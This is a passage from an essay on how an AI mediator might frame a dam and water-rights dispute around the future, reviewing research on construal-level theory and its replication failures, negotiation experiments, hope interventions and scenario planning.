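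Still, an AI mediator can openly ask a farmer to summarize the delegate's account of the treaty, since being heard helped the Palestinians in the experiment even though all the participants knew that the summarizers were following instructions. The farmer can summarize the account without agreeing with it or conceding anything. But the AI should not assume that its own summary will be enough, because Bruneau and Saxe did not test a listener from outside the conflict. Even if a language model restates the tribe's grievance perfectly, that may help no more than writing an essay nobody reads.

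### Delay that pays one side

McCartney, Holt and Clogg, writing for the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources, recommend a longer timeframe partly because it "relieves pressure to find a solution". Less pressure may help both sides think when both are suffering, but if only one side is suffering, pressure on the other may be all it has to bargain with. In the valley only the tribe is going without, so a long, friendly series of sessions about 2056 would suit the farmers well even if it produced nothing.

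To check for this, a mediator can ask each side privately what another year of talks would cost it. It can also propose an interim measure, such as releasing some water for fish while the talks last. A side that likes the long view, asks for one more study and turns down every interim measure is probably playing for time. It is only probable, because a farmer with a loan payment due may have an honest reason to refuse to give up water this summer. But if delay does pay one side, the mediator should get an interim measure or a firm end date before it asks anyone about the future. (The choice of horizon can favour a side too, even when the talks are quick.)

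### A decision or a danger close at hand

Suppose inspectors doubt that a dam will survive next spring's floods. The people who live below it need to know who will lower the reservoir and when, and they won't learn that by discussing 2056. This failure is easy to miss when the conversation goes well, because both sides may describe a pleasant valley without mentioning the spring. In other cases it is obvious, because people answer a question about the next thirty years by talking about next month. In a blog post, the Institute for the Future (IFTF) argues that people living with violence can't think about the future because more basic needs come first, and that they therefore need special help to do it. It is plausible that basic needs come first, but if the violence is still going on and somebody could be stopping it, it doesn't follow that these people need help thinking about the future.

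People also feel less for those who will suffer later. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (2024), Coleman and DeSteno report four online experiments with 4,698 participants. In the first, 399 people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging, either in the present or 25 years from now. They expected Mary to be in about the same pain either way, but they felt less distressed when the accident was in the future (*d* = 0.23). Two experiments with a respiratory illness gave similar results (*d* = 0.28 at 25 years and 0.34 at 200 years). In the last of these, participants could give up to $20 to a clean-air charity. They offered $10.50 on average when they read that the charity helped people alive today and $9.89 when they read that it helped people in 200 years.

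These differences are small. The participants were Americans reading about strangers, and it's unclear whether the same holds for opponents who already dislike each other. Moving a dispute to 2056 will not by itself make people indifferent to an emergency, but it makes them slightly less concerned, which disadvantages whoever is being harmed today. In the valley, that means the tribe and the households below the dam. So a mediator should describe present harm in the present tense, even if it later asks about the future.

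The same research gives future questions some support. People who had imagined Mary ill in 2048 agreed more strongly that the lives of future people matter as much as lives today (4.33 on a seven-point scale, against 3.81 for people who had imagined Mary ill now). So a question about 2056 might lead people to give more weight to the lives of the valley's grandchildren, even though it weakens empathy. In the fourth experiment, Coleman and DeSteno asked some participants to spend 30 seconds picturing the sufferer's face and the sounds she made, and this raised empathy for a person 200 years away to the level felt for someone suffering today. A mediator that uses this technique has to apply it evenly. If it asks everyone to picture a child who has never caught a fish, it should also ask them to picture a family whose orchard has died.

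### Whether the parties expect a shared future

Some people in a dispute will never meet again. It would have been absurd to ask the buyer and seller in the jersey dispute what relationship they wanted in 2056. Other people will have to live side by side but can't imagine doing so peacefully. According to *Introducing the Bidimensional Model of Hope and its conceptual and methodological utilities*, one of the most widespread beliefs among Israelis and Palestinians is that their conflict can never be resolved, and this belief removes the motive to work for peace.

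That kind of despair can coexist with ordinary optimism. *Young generations' hopelessness perpetuates long-term conflicts* (Hasler, Leshem and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 209 Israeli Jews in which the median scores, on six-point scales, were 3.8 for hope for peace, 4.0 for hope about the future in general and 4.5 for optimism as a personality trait. Across six studies in Israel, Palestine and Cyprus, with a total of 119,671 participants, younger people had less hope for peace than older people. This gives reason to doubt that the young are the natural audience for questions about 2056.

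During the conversation, a mediator should check whom people include in their answers. If the farmers and the tribe each describe a valley in 2056 without the other, the question has led each side to imagine victory. A mediator can also ask separately what people want and what they expect, since someone who wants peace but thinks it's impossible may treat the exercise as a waste of time. The valley does fairly well on this test, because both sides intend to stay and depend on the same river.

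Psychologists in Israel tried one way a mediator might raise hope where there is none. They taught Jewish Israelis only that the world in general changes, and did not mention the conflict because they had seen that direct references to the other side can provoke a backlash. In each of three experiments, participants then used six-point scales to answer a seemingly unrelated survey about peace and about concessions on borders and Jerusalem.

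| What participants did | People analysed | Hope for peace | Support for concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an article saying the world changes, or one saying it doesn't | 53 | 4.23 vs 3.45 | 2.86 vs 2.05 |
| Drew a picture of a changing world, or of an unchanging one | 66 | 4.41 vs 3.89 | 3.66 vs 2.89 |
| Read that the world changes, or read about the look of generic drugs | 81 | 3.64 vs 3.12 | 3.19 vs 2.45 |

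The effect sizes range from *d* = 0.44 to 0.65. The third experiment is the most informative because it took place while the conflict was escalating and its comparison group read nothing about change, so the result can't be due to a gloomy article that lowered the comparison group's hope. Earlier experiments also made people more conciliatory by teaching them that groups or conflicts can change.

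Such impressive results from a small intervention call for caution because the samples were small and several *p*-values were only just below 0.05 (0.049 for hope in the third experiment). The researchers measured attitudes within minutes and did not follow up later. In two of the three experiments, people who had learned that the world changes still opposed concessions on average. The article and the professor in it were also invented, so a mediator who used it would be deceiving the parties, a problem the drawing task avoids.

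Two further limits matter for the valley. First, the researchers warn that people who find the present acceptable may become anxious at the thought of change and keen to defend what they have, which describes the farmers quite well. Second, all the participants were Jewish Israelis, the stronger party in the conflict. *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes*, a 2025 study that taught Jewish Israelis how the Northern Ireland conflict ended, has the same limitation. It suggests that people who lack basic rights may respond better to examples of oppressed groups that won justice, such as the movement against apartheid in South Africa. If so, the tribe might draw more hope from hearing about a river where another tribe won back its fishing rights than from being told that everything changes.

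Addressing a conflict directly may also loosen people's views of it. The editorial *Stories and Communication Behaviors in Conflict* describes work by Rosler and colleagues, who gave Jewish Israelis messages designed to loosen the beliefs that sustain the conflict. The messages created mixed feelings about the accepted story, and these feelings predicted support for peace negotiations.

### A quarrel about a present fact

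Some disputes that look like clashes of values are disagreements about facts. If the farmers and the tribe both want orchards and fish, but disagree about whether a bypass channel would let enough fish through, they need a biologist and a trial channel. Asking them to describe the valley in 2056 would only hide the disagreement. The farmers would describe a valley where the channel had worked, the tribe would describe one where it had failed, and each would think the other was being unreasonable.

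A mediator can often find out whether a dispute is mainly about facts by asking, "What would you have to learn to change your mind?" If both sides name something measurable, such as fish counts or the cost of pumping, the next step is to agree on who will measure it and to accept the result in advance. An AI mediator should be slow to supply the answer itself, because a confident mistake would give one side an unfair advantage. If a delegate replies that no fish count would change anything because a promise must be kept, the facts are not the main issue.

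The dam dispute involves several contested facts, including how safe the structure is and whether pumps could water the orchards. Whether the fish would return after removal is harder to settle because nobody can measure that today. Both sides should see the range of experts' forecasts before they start imagining possible futures.

### Does looking ahead silence claims for justice?

Some critics object to futures methods, the techniques planners use to explore what might happen, for more fundamental reasons than bad timing. Enbaye (2025), in *Futures-Thinking*, collects arguments from writers who want to decolonize the field. One of them, Sohail Inayatullah, argues that the future is "not neutral but rather colonized". For example, a common diagram called the futures cone shows possible futures fanning out from a single point, the present, and leaves out the past.

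For the valley, the cone begins with a standing dam and farmers who have the water, so keeping the dam looks normal and removing it looks like a drastic step that someone has to justify. The tribe, however, sees building the dam as the drastic step. A question that starts from today treats the result of the broken treaty as normal, however the mediator words it. Enbaye also reports that some non-Western traditions understand time as cyclical, so people may not accept the separation of past from future. A mediator shouldn't guess whether this tribe thinks that way, but it can ask. Other critics ask who benefits from the exercise and whether people can speak without fear of reprisals.

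The objection is persuasive, but it applies to the question's starting point, not its future tense. "What would the valley look like in 2056 if the government honoured the treaty from now on?" is also about the future, and it puts the tribe's claim at the centre. The farmers could fairly complain that this version favours the tribe. So the objection doesn't rule out questions about the future, but it shows that a mediator can't claim to be neutral merely because they ask one.

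Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement illustrates the risk of focusing on the future and leaving the past for later. A report by Democratic Dialogue notes that people harmed by the violence felt a strong need for others to acknowledge their suffering, in public and in private. The agreement did acknowledge it, but as Conciliation Resources recounts, it did not recognize anyone's responsibility or give guidance on how to deal with the legacy of violence. That was among the uncertainties that obstructed its implementation, even though about 70% of voters had backed it. However, an agreement that tried to assign responsibility might never have been reached.

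Peacebuilders reply to the critics that nobody has to choose between the past and the future. In *Mapping Reconciliation*, Keys (2019) describes reconciliation as an attempt both to heal the effects of the past and to imagine a future in which communities depend on each other, with mixed results so far. Conciliation Resources promotes futures methods but describes them as no substitute for other approaches to peacebuilding, and it has also published a volume called *Making peace with the past*. Enbaye points to narrative foresight, in which people work on the stories and metaphors beneath a dispute, often through traditional storytelling, and then imagine a future they would want. Because the stories are about old grievances, the exercise includes the past. This reply is sensible, but the evidence for it comes largely from individual projects, and McCartney and colleagues admit that the impact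 of futures methods on mediation needs more proof.

If the process should cover both the past and the future, a mediator still has to decide which comes first. Starting with the past fits the experiments by Hameiri and Nadler, in which people learned of the acknowledgement before they answered questions about concessions. But a full reckoning could take years, and if the fish have to wait for it, the delay harms the tribe. Starting with the future may be the only option when neither side can bear to discuss the past. Enbaye describes workshops on the Georgian-Abkhaz conflict, held between 2000 and 2007, in which participants discussed what it would take for Georgia to let Abkhazia go and for Abkhazia to remain part of Georgia. Neither side had to give up its position to take part, and participants could name redress for an old wrong as a condition. Nobody in this research has compared the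 two orders on the same dispute.

In the dam dispute, the mediator should probably begin with a brief discussion of the past. A farmer summarizes the delegate's account of the treaty until the delegate accepts the summary, and the delegate does the same for the farmers' fears about their mortgages. A government official acknowledges the violation. The parties agree on an interim release of water for fish and on what to do about the spring floods, and they choose someone to measure what they dispute. Then the mediator asks the tribe privately whether it is willing to talk about 2056, with the treaty included in the discussion. If the tribe says no, or the government refuses to acknowledge anything, the mediator should keep to the question the parties brought.

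## Moving the question in time

Suppose people in the valley have dealt with the past and the tribe has agreed to talk about a later date. The easiest next step for a mediator is to change only the date in the question. An AI mediator can do this in one sentence in any dispute.

Most of the case for turning disputes into questions about the future comes from construal-level theory, and recent attempts to repeat the theory's basic experiments have gone badly. The negotiation experiments that the theory inspired should be assessed separately, because their results could be right even if the theory's explanation of them is wrong.

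### From distance to a trade

A construal is the way a person pictures something. According to construal-level theory, people picture things more abstractly when those things are far away in time or space, involve people unlike themselves, or are unlikely to happen. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year before, you think of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, you think about what to wear and how to get from your hotel to the ceremony.

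For a mediator, the theory offers a chain of four steps:

1. The mediator sets the agreement some years ahead.
2. The parties think about it more abstractly, in terms of purposes instead of details.
3. Thinking about purposes makes it clearer to them which issues matter most.
4. Each side gives way on what matters little to it, in return for what matters a lot.

The last two steps draw on an old piece of negotiation advice, which Wening (2020) illustrates in *Construal Level and its Influence on Outcomes and Processes* with a story about two sisters who want the same orange. Neither gives in, so they cut it in half. Then they find out that one only needed the peel for a cake and the other only wanted the juice. If they had talked about why they wanted the orange, one could have had all the peel and the other all the juice.

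In the valley, a farmer who pictures next month may think about which canal gate stays open on which day. The same farmer picturing an agreement ten years away would probably think about keeping the orchards alive. With that in mind, the farmer would care a great deal about water and very little about the design of a fish channel, while the tribe would have the opposite priorities. The two sides could then make the trade that raised each side's score from 50 points to 75.

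Such a trade could also come about in other ways, for example if a mediator proposed it. But if changing the date does not make people think more abstractly, this explanation fails at its second step, even if the later steps hold.

### One question with two dates

To use temporal distancing on the dam, the mediator could send both sides this message:

> Suppose your agreement takes effect next month and settles how much river water the orchards get, how fish pass the dam, and how fast the construction crews work. What would you most want in it, and what could you give up to get that?

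Or it could send this one:

> Suppose your agreement takes effect in ten years. From then on, it settles how much river water the orchards get, how fish pass the dam, and how fast the construction crews work. What would you most want in it, and what could you give up to get that?

The two versions differ only in the date, and the parties talk today in both, so if the answers differ, the date is the likely reason. Postponing the talks would be another form of distance, and a much worse one in the valley, because the tribe would have to wait for the talks as well as the fish.

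Even the ten-year prompt changes more than perspective. An experimenter can give negotiators the same list of points whatever the date, but in the valley the date itself matters to both sides. Ten years from now, many farmers will have paid off much of their loans, and the tribe will have gone another ten years without fish. A farmer might offer generous fish passage in the second version simply because somebody else will be running the farm by then.

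The mediator can deal with this by having the parties explore terms using the distant date, then settle them using a real one. After the parties have answered the ten-year question, the mediator asks, "Which of these terms would you change if the agreement started next month?" If the farmers keep their offer, the distant date may have helped them see a trade. If they withdraw it, they were willing to be generous only later.

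### Negotiators who looked further ahead

In 2006, Henderson, Trope and Carnevale reported three experiments on time and negotiation. In the first, they varied how far off the negotiation was. When it was further off, people had a weaker preference for settling the issues one at a time over considering several together.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied how far in the future the negotiated event was, as the ten-year prompt does. When the event was more distant, people were more interested in conceding on the issue they cared about least and less interested in conceding on the issue they cared about most. In the third experiment, which measured behavior, negotiators with a more distant event made a larger share of offers that covered several issues at once. They were also more likely to concede on their lowest priority in exchange for a concession on their highest, and they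 reached better individual and joint outcomes.

This is what a mediator would hope for, with one exception. Distance made people less willing to give way on their top priority. That does no harm if the two sides have different top priorities, as the farmers and the tribe do in the points table. But if both cared most about water, the farmers for their canals and the tribe for the river, looking ten years ahead might make both more stubborn about the one issue they had to settle. The buyer and seller in the jersey dispute did share a top priority, the refund. So an AI mediator should ask each side privately for its priorities before it moves the date, and be wary of moving it if both rank the same issue first.

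Physical distance seemed to help too. The University of Texas at Austin's *Distance may be key in successful negotiations, new study shows* (2011) describes experiments by Henderson. In the first, 52 undergraduates negotiated by text with a partner. Negotiators did better when they believed their partner was far away. According to The Psychologist, participants' answers to a questionnaire ruled out a mundane cause, such as worry about bumping into a nearby partner afterwards.

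The advantage of distance disappeared when Henderson had negotiators think about why they wanted a particular outcome, presumably because those with nearby partners were now thinking about their motives too. If that is right, a mediator doesn't need distance. It can ask the farmers why they want the water and the tribe why it wants the dam gone, as ordinary reframing already does, without a ten-year delay that suits one side.

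### Expecting peace and making concessions

A second set of experiments concerns conflicts between groups, which are closer to the valley's dispute than a negotiation between two students is. Halevy and Berson (2022), in *Thinking about the distant future promotes the prospects of peace*, reason that peace is an abstract idea and so fits better with a distant date, a match they call "construal fit". People find matching ideas easier to process, and they think this ease makes a forecast of peace in 2050 more believable than one of peace next year.

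They tested this in six experiments, which Simmons (2022) describes in *Give Peace a Chance… Eventually*, written for Stanford's business school. In the first, run in 2019, 200 people thought about the Middle East in either 2020 or 2050. They then rated their agreement with statements, including one that Israelis and Palestinians would coexist peacefully, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 2.9 for 2020 and 3.9 for 2050. A second experiment, comparing 2020 with 2030, found the same pattern for eastern Ukraine.

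Halevy and Berson asked about war as well as peace, to address the objection that any change becomes more likely when there is more time for it. People thought peace between the United States and Iran was more likely in 2030 than in 2020, but full-scale war was less likely. The participants in this experiment, and in another about Britain and Europe at the time of Brexit, belonged to one of the sides, but this made no difference to the results.

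The researchers also invented a land called Velvetia, where nobody could have prior opinions about the two tribes. *HB22 S5*, a public copy of the data from that experiment, includes the design and wording. Some people learned that the tribes were at war and others that they were at peace. They rated how likely war or peace would be next year and in 20 years, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The file contains two answers from each of 277 people. Participants thought that any change was more likely in 20 years than in one, but the extra time made a bigger difference to a move from war to peace than to the reverse.

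Halevy and Berson read this asymmetry as a sign of construal fit. A simpler reading is that people know a war can start overnight while peace usually takes years. Someone who believes this will give the same answers even if they find no idea easier to process than another. The basic finding, that people expect peace more when they think further ahead, does not depend on which reading is right.

It is less clear how a mediator can use the finding, because the experiments measured forecasts, and none of the questions Simmons describes asked people to give anything up. A farmer who becomes convinced that the valley will be at peace by 2056 might take this as a reason to work on the relationship now. He might equally conclude that the dispute will resolve itself and that he can keep his water in the meantime. Even the higher forecast in the first experiment was slightly below the middle of the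 scale, so people had moved from fairly firm doubt to mild doubt.

Halevy wants leaders to describe peace as an eventual goal and to pair it with concrete steps people can take tomorrow, beginning with a ceasefire in a case like Ukraine. This advice is more balanced than the slogan "think about the distant future". For the dam, it would mean pairing a question about 2056 with a release of water this month.

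### A replication in 78 laboratories

All of this work assumes that a later date makes people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues tested that assumption with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, in a study published in a journal in 2026. Before collecting any data, they had peer reviewers examine the plan and wrote the code for the main analyses.

Their measure was the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose. In the original 1998 experiment on time, 32 people imagined doing 19 such activities either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined doing them next year chose many more abstract descriptions.

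The researchers repeated this experiment and a later one about physical distance as closely as they could. They found no suitable experiment to repeat for the other two kinds of distance, so they designed new, similar ones.

| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Replication (*d*) | Original (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | A new apartment just outside the participant's city | One just outside a distant city | 0.04 | 0.55 |
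| Social | Somebody much like the participant | Somebody very different | −0.27 | none |
| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of a job and will move if they get it | The chance is 5% | 0.03 | none |

A positive number means that distance made people's choices more abstract, as the theory predicts. For time, people chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 when they imagined next year, and 9.09 when they imagined tomorrow. With an effect of the original size, a random person from the "next year" group would score higher than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74 times in 100. With the new estimate, it is 52 times in 100, close to the 50 expected if there were no effect.

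The effects of space and likelihood were too small to distinguish from zero, and social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect. This reversal came from the questionnaire. When the researchers had other people rate the descriptions, they rated the abstract ones as clearly more pleasant (*d* = 0.75 when raters compared the two side by side). Participants may have picked the abstract descriptions for people who resembled them because those descriptions were more flattering. Once the researchers corrected for pleasantness, the effect of social distance fell to almost exactly zero.

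This flaw affects a large literature, since the form is the field's most widely used measure of abstraction. The older experiments were also small. Half had 70 participants or fewer, whereas an experiment would need about 4,900 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of time as small as the new estimate. The typical older experiment had about a 5% chance.

A second project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It repeated 20 published studies, each with two and a half times as many people as the original, 6,513 in all. Nineteen failed to replicate. Because the studies were drawn at random, the auditors can't be accused of picking the weakest ones.

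### The theory's defenders

Supporters of the theory have replied. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the multi-laboratory study, blames the failure on how the replicators carried it out. It argues that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language they took the study in, that translations lost the original meaning, and that the instructions about distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness. It also argues that the checks on these instructions didn't test the ones participants had received. The commentators reanalysed some of the data and ran a new replication, and they report an effect of temporal distance in both.

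Calderon and colleagues had already run checks relevant to several of these complaints. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants could not correctly recall when they were supposed to imagine the activities taking place, but excluding them left the estimate unchanged at 0.08. Results differed between laboratories by little more than chance would produce, whereas bad translations should have produced large differences, with a strong effect wherever the translation was good.

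The complaint about weak instructions is harder to settle. People rated "next year" as much more distant than "tomorrow" (*d* = 0.98), but each person rated wording from an experiment they had not taken part in, so that earlier answers would not affect the ratings. The ratings show that the words convey distance, but the commentators are right that this does not show participants felt any distance while choosing descriptions of brushing their teeth.

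The pleasantness problem may even have hidden part of the effect of time. Calderon and colleagues estimated that when two descriptions are equally pleasant, imagining next year raised the odds of choosing the abstract one by about 25%. Someone who would otherwise choose it half the time would then choose it about 55% of the time. The effect is still modest, but this estimate is a clearer sign of it than the headline figure.

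Imagining a more distant future probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, but far less so than the 1998 experiment suggested. The replication compared tomorrow with next year, so it can't rule out a stronger effect at ten or thirty years. A defender of the ten-year prompt could reasonably ask for a test of those longer periods, but that evidence doesn't exist yet.

### Do the negotiation results survive?

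If time barely affects abstraction, abstraction can't be the main reason why distant negotiators made better deals. In a simple chain, the effects multiply. Suppose that thinking more abstractly by one standard deviation improved a pair's joint result by half a standard deviation, which would be impressive. A change of date that shifts abstraction by 0.08 would then improve the result by

$$0.08 \times 0.5 = 0.04$$

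standard deviations. An effect that small would be practically invisible. Calderon and colleagues' estimate for physical distance is about as small, and they calculate that it would take more than 18,000 people to detect it reliably.

Henderson, Trope and Carnevale may still be right. They measured offers and outcomes directly, and a later date could improve those in some other way, for instance by calming the parties or by making a concession feel like a smaller loss. But their results come from the literature in which 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies failed to replicate, so they need a replication of their own before a mediator relies on them, and nobody seems to have published one.

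Wening's dissertation comes closest. In four experiments, Wening led students in Germany to think abstractly or concretely, then had them negotiate face to face in pairs. In the first two, some pairs received negotiation materials written in abstract terms and others in concrete terms. In the other two, the students did a separate thinking exercise before negotiating. Time played no part in the experiments, so they test only the later steps of the chain.

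| Experiment | Pairs | Did abstract thinking improve joint results? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | Yes |
| 2 | 35 | Yes, in both negotiations |
| 3 | 38 | In the first negotiation, but not in the second |
| 4 | 41 | No, in none of three negotiations |

In the first experiment, abstract thinkers told each other more about what each outcome was worth to them, and this accounted for their better deals. In the second, they were better at working out the other side's priorities. Both findings fit the theory's account of how people discover a trade. The fourth experiment is a reason for caution but not a refutation, because a study with about 20 pairs in each condition can reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly *d* = 0.9. The successful experiments were small too, and small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

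Abstract thinking may also be the wrong aim for part of the work. *Cogito, Ergo Contraho* (2025) reports two South Korean experiments on deals in which negotiators redefine the issues instead of trading the ones on the list. In the first, with 114 undergraduates, concrete thinking helped negotiators reach such deals. Switching between the big picture and the details had benefits in the second, with 96 students. Negotiators have to look closely at what an issue consists of to split it into parts.

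These results are compatible with Wening's if the two kinds of thinking suit different stages. In a typical scored negotiation, the researchers have already listed the issues, and people only need to work out which matter most. The valley dispute starts with a single question, whether the dam should come out. Before anyone can trade water for fish passage, the parties have to notice that the orchards need water mostly in July, or that the fish need a way past the dam only during their run. So the mediator should probably ask for details first ("What do you need from the river each month?") and for priorities afterwards.

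### What the other side will do next spring

A question about the future might also help, apart from any effect of abstraction, because people who expect to deal with each other again have something to lose by behaving badly now.

Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Suppose that each spring the farmers decide whether to release water for the fish, and the tribe decides whether to let the farmers' new pipeline cross its land. If both cooperate, each gains 3. If both refuse, each gains 1. If only one refuses, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In a single spring, each side does better by refusing, because it gains 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other refuses.

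Now let $p$ be the chance that there will be another spring after each one, and suppose that a side which refuses once will never get any cooperation again. A side that always cooperates can expect 3 every spring, or $3/(1-p)$ in total. A side that refuses gets 5 the first time and 1 every spring after that. Cooperation is worth it if

$$\frac{3}{1-p} \ge 5 + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which works out as $p \ge 0.5$. With these payoffs, the two sides have a selfish reason to cooperate as long as they think the relationship is at least as likely to continue as to end.

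People don't always notice this, and groups are usually more competitive than individuals in such games. *Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences* reports an experiment in which participants played the prisoner's dilemma more than once, some as individuals and some in groups. The researchers asked some of them to predict how their first choice would affect the opponent's second choice. Groups that made this prediction competed less than groups that didn't, while individuals competed little either way.

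A mediator can easily borrow the method. It could ask the farmers, "If you hold back the water this spring, what do you expect the tribe to do about the pipeline next spring?" and ask the tribe the matching question. Unlike the ten-year prompt, this question is concrete, and it is about next year and how each side will respond to the other. If people cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, a question about next spring may encourage cooperation much more than a vague question about 2056, which may have no effect.

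An experiment can also separate the two explanations. Henderson's negotiators did better when they thought their partner was far away, which is hard to explain by their expecting future dealings, since people are more likely to run into somebody nearby. The 2006 experiments are more ambiguous, because an agreement that takes effect much later may give people more time in which they must get along, and that alone could make them more accommodating.

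The remedy works only on people who expect the other side to be able to retaliate. If the tribe had no pipeline route to withhold, an honest farmer would answer that nothing much would happen next spring, and the question would only remind everyone who holds the power. Between two hostile sides, the question could also sound like an invitation to make threats.

### Bringing the dispute closer

Some evidence suggests that a mediator should reduce the distance rather than increase it. In *Psychologists have discovered a surprisingly simple technique to reduce political polarization*, Dyer and Williams (2024) present their research as a way to bring liberals and conservatives closer together by having people think about how an issue could affect them personally.

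The paper behind the headline, *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* (Dyer, Herbst and colleagues, 2023), supports about half of that. It analysed answers from 453 Americans. Some spent two minutes writing about how one of three acts could matter to them: somebody disrespecting an elder, which conservatives tend to condemn more; a company lying about its pollution, which the researchers expected liberals to condemn more; or infidelity. The rest listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 7.

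Liberals who had written about the elder rated the disrespect at 5.37 on average, compared with 4.67 for other liberals (*d* = 0.45). Conservatives who had written about the polluter rated the lie at 5.94, compared with 5.85 for other conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that conservatives already disapproved of the polluter, partly because the company was lying, so there was little left to change.

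So closeness narrowed the disagreement on only one issue, and only by making liberals more disapproving. For the valley, this could be useful or harmful. If a farmer writes for two minutes about how it would feel if the government broke a contract the farm depended on, the farmer may come to see the broken treaty as a more serious wrong, which is what the tribe has been asking for. But if the mediator makes every grievance feel closer, everyone may end up angrier about more things. Dyer and Williams raise the opposite possibility, that making threats feel less personal could help people work together on a realistic solution. Their experiment measured moral judgments and did not test whether anyone became more willing to compromise.

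Dyer and colleagues also cite experiments suggesting that abstract thinking makes people more polarized, probably because they fall back on their core values, and that concrete thinking makes them less so. If that is right, the ten-year prompt has a drawback even where the theory holds. The farmers and the tribe might find it easier to trade water for fish passage but also become more certain that the other side is wrong about the treaty. Other studies they cite found that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when it seems further away in time, but judge their own more leniently, which could make a mediator's job harder. These findings come from the same field as the ones that failed to replicate, so there is the same reason to doubt them.

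Mediators who like questions about the future sometimes cite the 1978 Camp David talks between Israel and Egypt. According to *Back to the future*, the talks had gone on for days without an agreement when President Jimmy Carter brought up grandchildren, and the leaders signed later that day. The paper suggests that Carter may have shifted their attention from the present to the future. He may equally have made the stakes personal, since leaders know and love their grandchildren. The settlement also depended on how the negotiators divided control of the Sinai peninsula. *Cogito, Ergo Contraho* explains that they separated sovereignty, which Egypt wanted, from security, which Israel wanted. Egypt got the land back, and the two sides agreed to keep it demilitarized.

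An AI mediator could combine these elements by asking each person in the valley to name a child they know, describe what they would like that child to be able to do on the river one day in July 2046, and say what would have to happen this year to make it possible. This ties a distant date to a specific day and a child the person knows. No experiment has compared this question with the plain ten-year prompt, so it is a reasonable guess rather than a tested method.

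## Writing scenarios with the opposing sides

Even when a question has a new date, each person still answers it separately. A mediator can also ask the farmers and the tribe to write something together, such as a few short stories about how the valley could turn out. Armies and companies have long used scenarios like these to prepare for events they can't control. *Learning from Experience* (Kahane, 2010) describes how facilitators began using them in 1991 with people on opposite sides of a conflict.

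### What people accept when they accept a scenario

People easily confuse scenarios with forecasts, visions and proposals. The difference is in what somebody accepts by agreeing.

| | Example from the valley | What agreeing means |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "By 2056 the river will carry a fifth less water in summer." | This will probably happen. |
| Vision | "In 2056 the valley has both orchards and fish." | I want this. |
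| Proposal | "The government should remove the dam by 2035." | Somebody should do this. |
| Scenario | "Electricity gets so expensive that farmers can't run their pumps, and half of them sell their land." | This could happen. |

Opposing sides need to agree on less to write a scenario than to write a forecast, a vision or a proposal. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 10% chance that the dam will be gone by 2056 and dreads it, while the tribe's delegate thinks there is a 60% chance and hopes for it. They disagree about all three, but both think it could happen, so they can write the story of how it happens. To do that, they have to work out who would pay, where the orchards would get water and how long the fish would take to return, all of which they would have to discuss in a settlement anyway.

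A forecast can also do damage that scenarios are less likely to do. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns in *From Prediction to Foresight* that predictions may help bring about what they predict. If an AI mediator announced an 80% chance that the dam would be removed, banks might stop lending to the farmers.

Bojer and Winter (2024), facilitators at Kahane's firm, explain the appeal from experience in *Transformative scenarios*. When people discuss what will happen, they compete to be right, and when they discuss what should happen, they argue for their own interests. A question about what *could* happen has many right answers, and nobody knows them all. They also believe that asking this question helps people with less power, because rank and persuasive skill matter less when nobody has to win. That is plausible, but it is the impression of people who sell the method.

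The dispute can shift to which stories are plausible. If the farmers insist that no government would ever remove a working dam, they can keep removal out of every story without arguing against it. *Futures for Dialogue in the Context of Hong Kong's Protests* (Simpson, 2020) describes something similar in a pilot workshop with 16 people, who were reluctant to discuss a prepared scenario in which Hong Kong increasingly accepted Beijing's role. When the facilitator pressed them, they came up with benefits for universities and businesses that they had not considered. A sensible rule for the valley would be to keep a story if its supporters can explain, step by step, how it could come about, even if the other side thinks it unlikely.

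### Five steps, and who decides at each

Kahane calls his five-step method transformative scenario planning because the participants want to change the future as well as prepare for it.

1. Convene a team. Organizers whom all sides can accept decide who takes part. They look for influential people from every part of the conflict, who speak for themselves and not for their organizations.
2. Observe what is happening. Facilitators often interview people one by one first. The team then decides what it knows, what it doesn't know, and which drivers matter most. (A driver is a force that could push events one way or another, such as rainfall or an election.)
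3. Construct stories about what could happen. The team decides which few stories are plausible and worth telling, and what to call them. Facilitators and an editor may help with the writing.
4. Find what can and must be done. Participants decide what each story would mean for them, which parts they could influence and which they would have to live with. Facilitators discourage people from arguing for what they want during the third step, but those wishes belong here.
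5. Act. Each person or organization decides for itself what to do, and nothing the team wrote binds anyone.

Writing scenarios with the opposing sides takes a lot of time. For a project on Brazilian schools, facilitators interviewed 71 education leaders, and 41 of them then met four times over a year, for two or three days each time. A project on Cyprus, which finished in early 2023, involved equal numbers of Greek and Turkish Cypriots, and each participant spent about 15 days on it. They met in Austria because they could not talk openly enough on the island.

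The fourth step, "what's next?", seems to be the hardest. Bojer and Winter call it a major challenge, since people who have written stories together may still want different ones to come true. They find that it works best in smaller groups whose members already depend on each other or have more in common. That is awkward for a mediator, because the farmers and the tribe would split up just when they needed a joint decision.

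### Mont Fleur, South Africa

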